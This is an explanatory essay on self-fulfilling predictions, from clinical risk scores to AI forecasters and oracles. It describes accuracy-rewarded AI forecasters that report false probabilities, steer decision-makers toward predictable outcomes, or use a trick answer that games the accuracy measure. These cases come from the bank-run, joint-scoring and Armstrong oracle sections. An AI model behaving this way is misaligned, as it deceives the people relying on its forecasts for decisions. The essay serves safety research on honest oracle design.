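The original score of 30 percent was correct for patients who had radiotherapy, and the refitted score of 10 percent is correct for patients who did not. But doctors who withhold treatment because of a low score assume that these patients have poor prospects whatever anyone does, which is false because treatment would save 20 in every 100 of them. The follow-up data seem to confirm the assumption because most patients with low scores die, and the new records contain no similar patients who were treated.

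Better reasoning would not necessarily prevent the mistake, because the same prediction can support opposite decisions depending on how the patients in the model's training data were treated. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who reads a model's prediction that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the model learned from patients who had minimal treatment, a heavy treatment might prolong the patient's life. If it learned from patients who had the heaviest treatment available, palliative care is probably kinder.

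They simulated a perfectly rational doctor who uses such a prediction to learn how well a treatment works. In a simplified version, suppose patients live 4 months without chemotherapy and each unit of the drug adds 1 month. Past patients received 12 units, so the model correctly predicts 16 months. A doctor who wrongly thinks they received 30 units will conclude that 30 units added 12 months, or 0.4 months each. Ten more units then seem to add only 4 months, when they would add 10. If the doctor thinks the side effects are worth bearing only for a gain of more than 5 months, the patient will not get the larger dose.

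In the full simulations, a doctor's false belief about past treatment could leave patients worse off than if the doctor had never seen the prediction. When the doctor was wrong only about how well the drug worked, the prediction corrected the error. Calibration does not solve the problem, because it concerns outcomes under the old treatment policy and the doctor is considering a different one. Real doctors do not update their beliefs as neatly as the simulated ones, but the result shows that harm can occur even when a doctor reads the prediction carefully.

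The researchers fitted the radiotherapy model to patients whose outcomes were already settled, so its training was consequence-invariant and did not select for the false belief. Its output is misleading but not functionally deceptive. That would change if a hospital tried out several scores and kept the one with the highest AUC in use, because this would tend to favor scores that led doctors to give up on low-scoring patients.

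### What is wrong with a prediction that comes true

King and Mertens ask what is wrong with self-fulfilling predictions themselves, whereas critics usually object to their results, such as poverty or death. Part of their answer is what they call a process mistake, which is treating something as fixed when one's own actions influence it. A lender makes this mistake when it regards the risk of default as a trait of the applicant, unaffected by the interest rate it charges. The mistake also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, because the people who built the score can say they were only predicting and the lender can say it was only relying on a prediction.

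The other part is that nobody gets a signal that anything has gone wrong. King and Mertens imagine a city whose crime-forecasting software has a bug that makes it name hotspots at random. One police captain uses the software in the usual way and sends extra patrols to the hotspots. More officers notice more crime, so recorded crime there rises and the captain comes to trust the software. Another captain uses the forecasts only to share out the hard shifts, without changing how many officers patrol each area. A third keeps officers away from the hotspots to reduce their stress. The second and third captains find that the forecasts do not match the crime figures, which gives them a reason to investigate that the first captain lacks.

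The people who act on a prediction and the people who develop the predictor can both be at fault. A prediction cannot fulfill itself unless somebody uses it. All three captains, for example, had the same forecasts, and only one made them come true. The hospital could also have used its model harmlessly by giving radiotherapy to the patients with the most to gain. However, the captains' software was faulty before any of them saw a forecast, and the first captain's patrols merely hid the fault. The developers of a medical score may also be the only people who know how past patients were treated, which Nyberg and colleagues' rational doctor needed to know. If the developers supply a score without that information, they share the blame for how doctors read it.

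Sometimes nobody has made a process mistake. Suppose doctors predict that a comatose patient will not recover and withdraw life support for that reason, and the patient dies. Everyone involved knows that the prediction led to the withdrawal, and the decision may have been right. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out. Doctors who trust a test more because it has never failed in such cases are mistaken, because these cases could not have revealed a failure. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) argues that this obstacle to learning is the core problem, and that it exists even when the patient would have died anyway.

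King and Mertens's account fits yes-or-no predictions better than probabilities. If patients are given a 30 percent chance of survival and a resulting change in treatment lowers their survival to 10 percent, the score has not come true. The ranking has, because low-scoring patients do even worse relative to the others. Anyone who checks calibration and knows that treatment has changed can still detect the error.

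### Separating the effect of a score from the facts behind it

To find out whether a score changed the outcome it predicted, an investigator would ideally compare similar people who got different scores. Often there are none, because a model gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded features. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) that, in general, such records can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the features, no matter how many there are.

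Suppose that for every $1,000 an applicant owes, a lender's risk score rises by 2 points and the default rate rises by 4 percentage points. The debt alone may cause the whole increase in defaults. Or the debt may cause 2 percentage points of it, and the higher interest rate that comes with a worse score may cause the other 2, at a rate of 1 percentage point for each point of the score. Both explanations fit every record, but changing the score would change the default rate only if the second is true.

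Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effects can come apart:

- **The score contains some randomness.** People with the same features then get different scores, and a comparison of their outcomes shows the effect of the score. In simulations, even a little noise was enough. For lenders, however, this would mean setting interest rates partly at random, which regulation does not currently allow.
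- **The score has a few discrete levels.** Patients just above and just below a cutoff are almost alike, but doctors may treat them differently. If survival otherwise changes smoothly with the patients' features, a sudden jump at the cutoff comes from the score. Applying the result to patients far from the cutoff requires assuming that the effects of the score and of the features simply add up.
- **The score depends on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome does.** If debt by itself raises the default rate in a straight line but the score curves upward with debt, any matching curve in the default rate comes from the score. The investigator has to have good reason to believe in the straight line.

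They tested these conditions on census income records with simulated effects of prediction, using only data collected under an old scoring model to forecast outcomes under a new one. When any of the three conditions held, including the old scores as an input made the forecasts about as accurate as if the data had come from the new model. When none held, including the scores made the forecasts worse. All of these methods require a record of the predictions, which few public datasets contain. They also assume that one person's score does not affect anyone else's outcome.

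None of the three conditions holds in the radiotherapy example, where a single yes-or-no feature determines both the score and the treatment. The hospital could notice that survival had fallen from 30 to 10 percent, but other things may have changed over the same period. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster-randomized trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers see the score and others do not. The researchers then compare patient survival between the two groups, rather than the model's accuracy.

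### Evidence from hospitals

Direct evidence that a deployed model has made its predictions come true is hard to find, even in papers from 2025 and 2026. *Prediction without intervention* (2026), a review of models that predict which patients will miss appointments, suggests one reason. Clinics seldom vary their response to a score systematically, and they rarely measure whether the response worked for a particular patient.

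*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts which neurological intensive care patients will die. In data from outside the development sample, nearly 70 percent of the patients it classed as high risk survived to leave the hospital. The paper advises against using the high-risk cutoff to withdraw life support. If doctors did so anyway, many patients who would have lived would die, and each death would count as a correct prediction.

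The closest field evidence concerns doctors' predictions. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after resuscitation at one center. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest when doctors might have limited their treatment. A few experts from a panel of 38 reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive if full treatment had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1 percent or more in 63.8 percent of cases, and every expert who reviewed the case did so in 15.9 percent.

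A 1 percent chance of recovery is a low threshold, and the typical estimate was below it. At least one expert estimated a chance of 10 percent or more in only 14.2 percent of cases. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where the same predictions go untested. However, when they reviewed 30 patients who had recovered, with the outcome hidden, their median answer was that recovery was more likely than not. The study cannot establish how many of the 1,431 would have lived, but it does show that the recorded deaths are weak evidence on that question. Counting all of these patients as possible recoveries would raise the share of good outcomes from 26 to 86 percent.

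Two remedies have some support. According to *The neurological phoenix* (2026), the 2025 guidelines tell doctors to wait at least 72 hours after a cardiac arrest before making a prognosis, because withdrawing life support earlier is common and may kill patients who could have recovered. For AI models, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In Elmer and colleagues' data, that would apply to about 60 percent of the patients. The rest would not be representative, because doctors withdraw life support from those who look least likely to recover.

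## A forecaster rewarded for accuracy: the bank run example

Training did not reward the hospital models for affecting patients. But a forecaster scored on events that its own forecasts influence can raise its score either by describing the world more accurately or by issuing forecasts that make those events easier to predict.

### Scores that reward honest forecasts

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and on what then happens. An obvious rule for rain is to use the probability the forecaster gave to the weather that occurred, so a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry. This rule encourages exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting that belief, but 0.70 from announcing that rain is certain.

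A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's actual belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. The quadratic score is strictly proper. It is twice the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. For a 70 percent forecast of rain, the squares add up to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so the forecaster gets 1.40 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it doesn't. The honest report now has an expected score of 0.58, compared with 0.40 for announcing certain rain. Developers train language models with another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

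Suppose a forecaster reports *p* when the true probability is *q*. With two possible outcomes, the expected quadratic score is

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² − 2(*p* − *q*)².

The last term is a penalty for error. The first two terms depend only on the true probability and measure how predictable the event is, adding up to 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a certainty. If the forecaster can't affect *q*, it can improve its score only by reducing the penalty, which it does by being honest. If the forecast changes *q*, the forecaster can also affect its score by changing how predictable the event is.

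### When a correct public forecast exists

Let *f*(*p*) be the true probability of an event once the forecast *p* is public. The forecast is correct when *p* is a fixed point of *f*, meaning *f*(*p*) = *p*.

Social scientists once suspected that such forecasts might be impossible. *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) explains why: if a forecaster adjusts the forecast to allow for people's reaction, people react to the adjusted forecast and make it wrong too, and so on without end. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast exists if the quantity being forecast has an upper and a lower limit and people's reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election polls the same year.

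For a single probability, the true value can't be below a forecast of 0 percent or above a forecast of 100 percent. If the true probability changes continuously with the forecast, the two must therefore be equal at some forecast from 0 to 100 percent. The crowd-hating dancers in the earlier example had no fixed point because their reaction was not continuous.

The theorem gives a forecaster no method for finding the fixed point. Palacio-Vera (2023) argues in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would need to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement, and might never learn it. Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding traffic jams are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and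 fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even when nobody could have made a correct private one, because the announcement gives people something to agree on.

Later work both narrowed and widened the 1954 result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence the data. The two results use different standards of accuracy. The 2025 paper uses a statistical standard, under which forecasts are accurate if a chosen set of tests can't distinguish the predicted outcomes from the real ones.

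Even so, a forecaster that could find a correct public forecast might have no reason to report it.

### Three correct forecasts of a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints the probability *p*, the true probability of a run becomes

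*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The second part is zero when *p* is 10, 60 or 90 percent, so these are the fixed points. Any other forecast is wrong. If the newspaper prints 50 percent, the true chance is 47.6 percent, and if it prints 70 percent, the true chance is 71.8 percent.

At a fixed point there is no penalty for error, so the expected quadratic score depends only on how predictable the event is. It is 0.82 at 10 percent, 0.52 at 60 percent and 0.82 at 90 percent. All three forecasts are honest and perfectly calibrated, but the two confident ones score much better because the less likely outcome happens only 10 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent of the time for the 60 percent forecast.

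Every strictly proper scoring rule has a version of this bias. For any report, the expected score plotted against the true probability is a straight line, because it is an average of two fixed scores weighted by that probability. An honest report always gets the highest expected score, so an honest forecaster's score follows the upper edge of these lines, which curves upward like a bowl. A fixed point that lies between two others, such as 60 percent here, therefore always scores worse than at least one of them.

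The quadratic score treats the two outcomes alike, so it doesn't favor 10 percent over 90 percent. An honest forecaster rewarded by this score would be indifferent between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail. Some other proper scoring rules treat the outcomes differently and would favor one of the two forecasts.

### A false forecast with a better score

So far the forecaster has been choosing among true statements. To see when a false one pays, suppose the depositors of another bank react more mildly, so that

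*f*(*p*) = 0.7 + 0.3(*p* − 0.7).

Each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance of a run by 0.3 points. The only fixed point is 70 percent, and a forecaster who reports it scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.580.

If the forecaster reports 85 percent instead, the true probability becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.745. The predictability of the event is then 0.745² + 0.255² = 0.620, and the penalty for error is 2 × 0.105² = 0.022, which leaves a score of 0.598. The forecaster has overstated the risk by 10.5 percentage points and scored higher than it would have by telling the truth. No other report scores higher, because the expected score for a report of *p* is 0.02 + 1.36*p* − 0.8*p*², which peaks at *p* = 0.85.

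This forecaster's only objective is a strictly proper accuracy score. It has no built-in stake in the bank, yet it reports 85 percent when its own model of depositors gives 74.5 percent. Reporting 85 percent improves its score only because readers believe the forecast. If they ignored it, an honest report would score best. This restores the second and third steps of the argument about deception, because the forecaster now has a result to bring about (a more predictable bank) and a false belief that helps. If training or a search over possible reports produced the 85 percent because that false belief improves the score, the report is functional deception. It arguably also passes Ward and colleagues' test for intentional deception, since the forecaster would have reported 74.5 percent if that had been the true chance regardless of its report.

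A system that compares the consequences of its reports in this way is not a pure predictor, even if its designers asked only for accuracy.

Readers who knew that the forecaster uses the quadratic score and that each point of the forecast moves the outcome by 0.3 points could correct the forecast from 85 to 74.5 percent. But their behavior would then depend on the corrected number, which would change *f* and with it the best report. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows *f* and its readers do not, which seems more likely if the forecaster is much more capable than they are.

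The newspaper's original bank is worse off. Once false reports are allowed, the tie between 10 and 90 percent disappears.

| Forecast of a run | True probability once published | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 8.1 percent | 0.838 |
| 3 percent | 8.2 percent | 0.844 |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 0.820 |
| 60 percent | 60 percent | 0.520 |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 0.820 |
| 100 percent | 94.6 percent | 0.892 |

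The forecaster scores highest by reporting that a run is certain. This report is false, because it causes a run only 94.6 percent of the time. A forecast of 3 percent would very probably have saved the bank.

### How common and how large the errors are

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, some reaction function makes a false report score better than the only fixed point, even if people's reactions dampen the effect of the forecast. They also show that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts that rule out an outcome completely.

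For the quadratic score with two outcomes, a short formula explains why. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 100 percent, it satisfies

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *s* × (*p* − 0.5),

where *s* is the slope of *f* at that point, or how much the true probability rises for each unit added to the forecast. In the second bank example, this is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. The error is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the best report happens to be 50 percent, and either would be a coincidence. When influence is positive, the error leans toward whichever outcome the forecaster already considers more likely.

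The formula also limits the error to half the slope, because no forecast can be more than 50 percentage points from 50 percent. If each one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by 0.05 points, the forecast is never wrong by more than 2.5 percentage points. In simulations where the outcome responded linearly to the forecast, errors reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5, where the limit is 25 points. At higher slopes the largest errors were smaller, because the outcome follows the forecast so closely that most forecasts are nearly true.

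The logarithmic score limits the error to less than half that size, because it severely penalizes confident mistakes. For the second bank, the best report under that score would be about 79.5 percent, and the true probability would be about 72.8 percent.

For events with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 948 usable random reaction functions and found the report with the best quadratic score for each. The average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10, about the distance produced by moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The middle half of the cases lay between 0.04 and 0.14. There is no reason to expect real reactions to forecasts to resemble these random functions, so the figures are little guide to how wrong an actual forecaster would be. But they show that large errors don't depend on a carefully chosen example.

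With two outcomes, a better scoring rule exists if the designer knows an upper limit on the slope. An exponential rule can then make the best report as close to the truth as the designer likes. But the penalty for a misreport varies enormously with the probability. For a slope of up to 0.3 and an error of at most one percentage point, a small misreport near 67 percent must lower the score about 150 times as much as the same misreport near 50 percent. Allowing less error makes this ratio grow exponentially, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has the same defect. An AI system trained on such a rule might be much less accurate at probabilities near 50 percent, where mistakes hardly affect its score.

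The exponential rule also favors one outcome over the other. If a run on the newspaper's bank were the favored outcome, the rule would produce a nearly accurate forecast of about 90 percent, making a run probable. If the labels were swapped, it would produce the forecast of about 10 percent. A designer who used this rule to make the forecaster honest would therefore also decide, perhaps without noticing, whether a run was likely.

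With three or more outcomes, no proper rule works in general. When only two outcomes are possible, a false report can only be too high or too low, and the rule can penalize both. With three, the forecaster can also shift probability from one outcome to another without becoming more or less confident overall. Whatever the rule, people could react to such a shift in a way that raises the forecaster's score. The smallest error the designer must accept grows in proportion to the forecaster's influence.

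### Holding the outcome fixed

These false reports all arise because the forecaster chooses the forecast and its effect together. A report is *performatively optimal* if it scores best when the forecaster takes its effect into account. The forecaster could instead treat the outcome as given and choose the report that scores best. A forecast is *performatively stable* if, once people have reacted to it, no other forecast would have scored better against the outcomes that followed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced this idea for machine learning models in general. For a forecaster with a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

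The second bank shows the difference. If the forecaster publishes 85 percent, the true probability is 74.5 percent. The best report would be 74.5 percent if that probability stayed fixed, so 85 percent is not stable. But publishing 74.5 percent changes the true probability to 71.4 percent, and publishing that changes it to 70.4 percent. Repeating this step leads to 70 percent, where the forecast matches the true probability.

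This is the same repeated retraining that ended with nobody paying for the shared defense. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when retraining converges to a stable point. In the banking examples, convergence requires a slope of less than 1 near the fixed point. In a survey of later work, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions to several forecasters retraining at once, to people who lose trust after inaccurate predictions, and to generative models trained on their own output. The extension to generative models requires that output to be a small enough part of the training data.

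All of these results require the model's influence to be limited in some way. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, relaxes this requirement. If the data contain what Hardt calls a stable signal, suitably regularized retraining converges to the direction of that signal even if the model's influence is far stronger than the signal. Regularization here means a penalty that keeps the model from fitting the data too closely. The result is less useful for probability forecasts because adding such a penalty to a proper score makes the score improper, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. The forecaster would then have a reason to misreport even if it had no influence.

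Convergence does not guarantee a good outcome either. At the newspaper's bank, a first forecast of 50 percent leads to 47.6, then 44.6, then 41.0, and eventually 10 percent. A first forecast of 70 percent leads to 71.8 and eventually 90 percent. The honest forecast of 60 percent is a tipping point, and the slightest error sends retraining down to 10 percent or up to 90. These two confident forecasts would also score better than the honest one, but retraining ends at them because depositors' reactions lead back to them.

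Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than a forecaster that picks its fixed point to raise its score. The forecasts are true, so people can rely on them, and nothing is searching for ways to make the world more predictable. People could also restrict such a forecaster to questions with a single acceptable fixed point. Prediction markets have a similar advantage when each trader has little weight in the market price. Each trader then gains little by moving the outcome, and the market as a whole ends up close to a fixed point.

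### Making forecasters compete

Some situations have no fixed point, so retraining never settles on one prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. If the model predicts 90 percent, these patients get extra care and only 20 percent die. After retraining on this result, the model predicts 20 percent, so patients of this type lose the extra care and 90 percent die. The prediction crosses the threshold again with each retraining.

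A model that chose the best-scoring report would predict exactly 70 percent. That is the highest prediction that doesn't trigger extra care, and so the closest the model can get to the 90 percent who die without it. Its expected quadratic score is 0.74. A prediction just above 70 percent would save most of the patients but score only about 0.18, because only 20 percent of them would die.

The hospital could instead ask for two conditional predictions, one for each level of care, and then choose. Each prediction would already take the hospital's reaction into account, but the hospital can check only the prediction for the care it gives, so it would never discover a lie about the other option. The model can truthfully report a 90 percent risk of death without extra care and falsely report a 95 percent risk with it. The hospital then sees no point in extra care, and the model scores 0.82 on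 the true prediction. If both predictions had been honest, the hospital would have given extra care and the model would have scored only 0.68, because an 80 percent chance of survival is less certain than a 90 percent chance of death. Hudson cites Othman and Sandholm's 2010 proof that no scoring rule treating all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is one forecaster and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

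Hudson's remedy is to use two or more forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable outcome then raises every forecaster's score equally, so the gain cancels out. The hospital judges each option by the most favorable prediction it has received for that option.

Suppose one model tells the lie about extra care and the other honestly predicts a 20 percent risk. The hospital gives extra care and 20 percent of the patients die. The honest model scores 0.68 and the other −0.445. Each model's final score is its own score minus the other's, so the honest model gets 1.125 and the liar −1.125. If both told the lie, each would get zero, and either could gain 1.125 by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the hospital chooses the option it would prefer if it knew the facts. Hudson also proves that a scoring rule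 that treats all outcomes alike must have this zero-sum form to guarantee that result, so such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

Hudson also trained small neural networks on a simulated decision problem with eight options and eight outcomes, deliberately using a method that accounted for how each prediction would affect the choice. Networks trained only on their own accuracy became very accurate about the options simulated users chose, because their predictions steered users toward predictable options. Their accuracy across all options fell sharply, and users stopped benefiting from further training. With zero-sum scores, both accuracy and users' benefits kept rising. Zero-sum training with two slightly different predictions from the same network also removed manipulation that a network had already learned, and it worked faster than taking away the reward for manipulation.

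The main theorems rest on the strong assumption that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose one of them knows nothing and always answers 50 percent. Its quadratic score is 0.5 whatever happens, so subtracting it from the other forecaster's score does not cancel the advantage that forecaster gets from a predictable outcome. More generally, a forecaster that knows which options its rivals understand poorly could gain by steering the hospital toward those options. Two copies of the same model would know the same things, but the scheme would then depend on each copy treating the other's answer as fixed, even though both will give the same answer.

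### Forecasting models trained on real events

Whether an AI forecaster learns to exploit its influence depends partly on how it is trained. Ordinary supervised training calculates how a slightly different forecast would have scored with the same outcome, and adjusts the forecaster accordingly. For the second bank, this pushes a forecast of 85 percent down toward the observed 74.5 and, over many rounds, to 70. In reinforcement learning, the system tries various forecasts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the newspaper publishes each forecast before the event, the scores reflect the forecasts' effects on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy gradients, a common form of reinforcement learning, would therefore push the forecast toward 85 percent.

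Developers who trained language models to forecast with reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026 generally used questions whose answers were already known, such as closed prediction-market questions or questions written from old news reports. The model hadn't seen the answer, but the event was over, so its forecast could not affect the outcome. On such questions the slope of *f* is zero, and the honest report has the best expected score under either training method. This training is consequence-invariant, even though it rewards predictions of real events.

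That would change if a company published a model's forecasts, scored them against the outcomes, and used the scores as rewards. Learning to exploit the forecasts' influence by trial and error alone would still be slow. At the second bank, the advantage of reporting 85 percent over 70 is only 0.018, and chance variation in the scores is much larger. A learner that compared average scores would need more than 6,000 published forecasts of each number before the difference reached two standard errors. A system that could already predict how depositors react could calculate the advantage without any trials.

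As in the earlier cases, selection outside the training algorithm could have the same effect. Hudson mentions competition between companies, and methods that train many versions of a model and keep the best. Hiding forecasts until the events are over would remove any reward for influencing those events. The counterfactual oracle is based on the same idea.

A harder problem is predicting what a model trained only on past events will do once people start to act on its forecasts. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein observe that such training data contain no cases in which the model's own prediction affected the outcome. Several ways of forecasting would therefore give the same answers in training and earn the same score. The model might predict what would happen if it had made no forecast, look for a forecast that stays true once published, or choose the forecast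 that makes the event most predictable. Hudson and Treutlein think that a forecaster that ignores all its own effects would be the safest kind, but is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely.

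## Question-answering machines: Armstrong's simulations and the Predict-O-Matic story

One proposal for making advanced AI safe is to build an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that most oracles would have an incentive to manipulate their users through their answers, and proposed two designs meant to remove it. In 2019 Armstrong reduced the problem to a story about a donation, then compared the two designs in a small simulation.

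### The perverse donor

A rich donor is willing to give a charity up to £2,000,000 and has already written a check for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict how much it will receive. Whatever the charity predicts, the donor tears up the check and writes one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, because the donor can't give less than nothing. A charity that wants to be right will therefore predict zero and get nothing.

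If the donor adds £1 instead, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The result would be the same if the adjustment were a penny or the first check were for a different amount. A charity that regularly met donors who subtract £1, and corrected its forecast each time, would predict £1,000,000, then £999,999, and so on down to zero. The feedback between prediction and reaction determines where the corrections end, regardless of how generous the donor is, which is what the charity wanted to know.

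Accepting rougher predictions doesn't help. If an error of £1 is acceptable, every amount from £1 to £2,000,000 is an accurate enough prediction, whatever the donor wrote on the first check.

The prediction of zero is true, but the charity's staff would probably conclude, falsely, that the donor never intended to give anything.

### How far a prediction can move an outcome

Armstrong himself finds the donor example implausible. Several people usually deliberate at length before a large donation, and a guess about the amount hardly affects their decision. He accepts that some predictions fulfill themselves, especially in politics, but thinks this mostly happens when the outcome was already close and a small influence could decide it. He suspects that events after a prediction usually turn out much as they would have without it.

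Later work on performative prediction describes the influence of forecasts as widespread. *When Predictions Shape Reality* mentions stock forecasts that change trading and climate forecasts that inform policy. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* calls this influence "a feature, not a bug", since people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. But Armstrong questions how large the effect is, and these examples don't settle that. Some large effects are also quite ordinary. If a grocer orders exactly as many loaves as a forecast predicts and twice as many customers want bread, the shop sells only the predicted number and the forecast looks perfect.

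Armstrong worries most about predictions that give people a new idea. Suppose the owner of a million-dollar company that makes $100,000 a year asks a capable AI system to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may conclude that some disaster is coming and close the company. If the answer is $10 million, the owner may search the company's projects for one that could possibly earn that much, find a single wild gamble, and put all the money into it. With that extra money, the gamble might pay off. A prediction of zero, $100,000 or $10 million could therefore come true.

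In a more fanciful version, the predicted profit is £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell SUPERINT when split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and turned into letters. A reader who takes this as advice to build a superintelligence might end up with a machine that could produce exactly that profit. Armstrong notes that the predictor would only need a model good enough to predict that this number would come true once announced, and that it need not be malicious or aim at a superintelligence.

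Whether a predictor would give such an answer depends on how reliably strange answers confirm themselves compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the system explores widely enough to find them. Armstrong thinks a simple system that has always issued ordinary stock forecasts is unlikely to stumble on one. He worries more about a system that gradually learns which ordinary forecasts best confirm themselves, and so gains experience in influencing people.

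### Four simulated oracles

In Armstrong's simulation, an oracle repeatedly predicts a number *x* between −5 and 5, and the program then draws an outcome at random. The average outcome depends on the prediction:

- 2*x* + 2 if *x* is below −1
- *x* + 1 if *x* is between −1 and 1
- −*x*²/2 + 19*x*/6 − 2/3 if *x* is above 1

The fixed points are −2 and 4. The random variation around the average also depends on the prediction *x*. Its standard deviation is 0 when *x* is below −2.5, 1 when *x* is between −2.5 and 1, and *x* when *x* is above 1. An oracle's loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome. At a fixed point, only the random variation contributes to the loss, so the expected loss is 1 at −2 and 16 at 4.

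Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss is zero. This region represents an answer that achieves perfect accuracy by tricking people or tampering with the system that measures accuracy.

| Oracle | How it picks an answer | Where it ended up | Expected loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deluded" | Average of all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3 percent of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
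| Low-bandwidth | Best of 11 whole numbers after trying each | −2 in 50.3 percent of runs, −3 in the rest | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Best of 101 numbers after trying each | 2.5, the trick | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Average of outcomes when nobody saw the answer | 1 | 1 if nobody sees the answer, 2 if people do |

The deluded oracle starts with a random guess and treats outcomes as if its predictions had no effect on them. Its results depend mostly on that first guess. When the prediction is just above −2, the average outcome is higher than the prediction, so the oracle's average climbs until it reaches 4. When the prediction is just below −2, outcomes are lower than the prediction and pull the average down to the limit of −5. Seventy percent of possible starting points lie above −2, which is close to the 69.3 percent of runs that ended at 4.

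At the fixed point 4, the deluded oracle is right on average, but the outcomes vary so much that learning has raised its loss above what it was early in the run. The forecaster in the bank run example would have avoided 4, because an unpredictable outcome lowers its score. The deluded oracle doesn't compare the effects of its answers, so nothing steers it toward the predictable fixed point instead. Its answer may mislead people about what would have happened without that answer, but nothing selects for this effect.

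Treutlein and Hudson prove a related result in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. They show that an oracle forecasting a single probability can settle only at a fixed point if it learns only by reducing its average loss over past rounds. Armstrong's runs that got stuck at −5 did not reach a fixed point, because the simulation allowed no answers below −5 while the outcomes averaged −8.

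The low-bandwidth oracle spends its first 1,000 turns trying the whole numbers from −5 to 5 and its other 9,000 turns repeating whichever had the lowest average loss. Two answers, −2 and −3, tie for the lowest expected loss. Answering −2 is correct on average, with some random variation, while answering −3 always produces an outcome of −4 and so is always wrong by exactly 1. Luck in the trials decides between them, so in about half the runs the oracle ends up giving a false answer every time. If people's reaction depends on believing the answer, this is functional deception, because the oracle selected −3 for the predictable outcome it produces.

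The high-bandwidth oracle follows the same procedure with 101 possible answers, from −5.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. That list includes 2.5, where the loss is zero, so the oracle always answers 2.5 once its trials are over. The low-bandwidth oracle avoided the trick only because its shorter list happened to leave out 2.5. That list also left out −2.5, which would have given a loss of 0.25 without any trick, so the restriction made the oracle somewhat less accurate.

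Armstrong invented the curve and the trick, so the simulation is no evidence that real people react this way or that such answers are available to real oracles. It does show that an oracle can't reliably produce a useful answer by ignoring its own influence or by searching for the best score, even when it has only one number to predict.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

A *counterfactual oracle* is scored only when nobody sees its answer. In the simulation, each turn has a one-in-ten chance of an "erasure", in which the program replaces the oracle's answer with zero before it can affect anything. The oracle is told which turns were erased and averages only their outcomes. The average outcome after a zero is 1, so its answer soon settles at 1. Answering 2.5 would not improve its score, because that answer can affect the outcome only if it is released.

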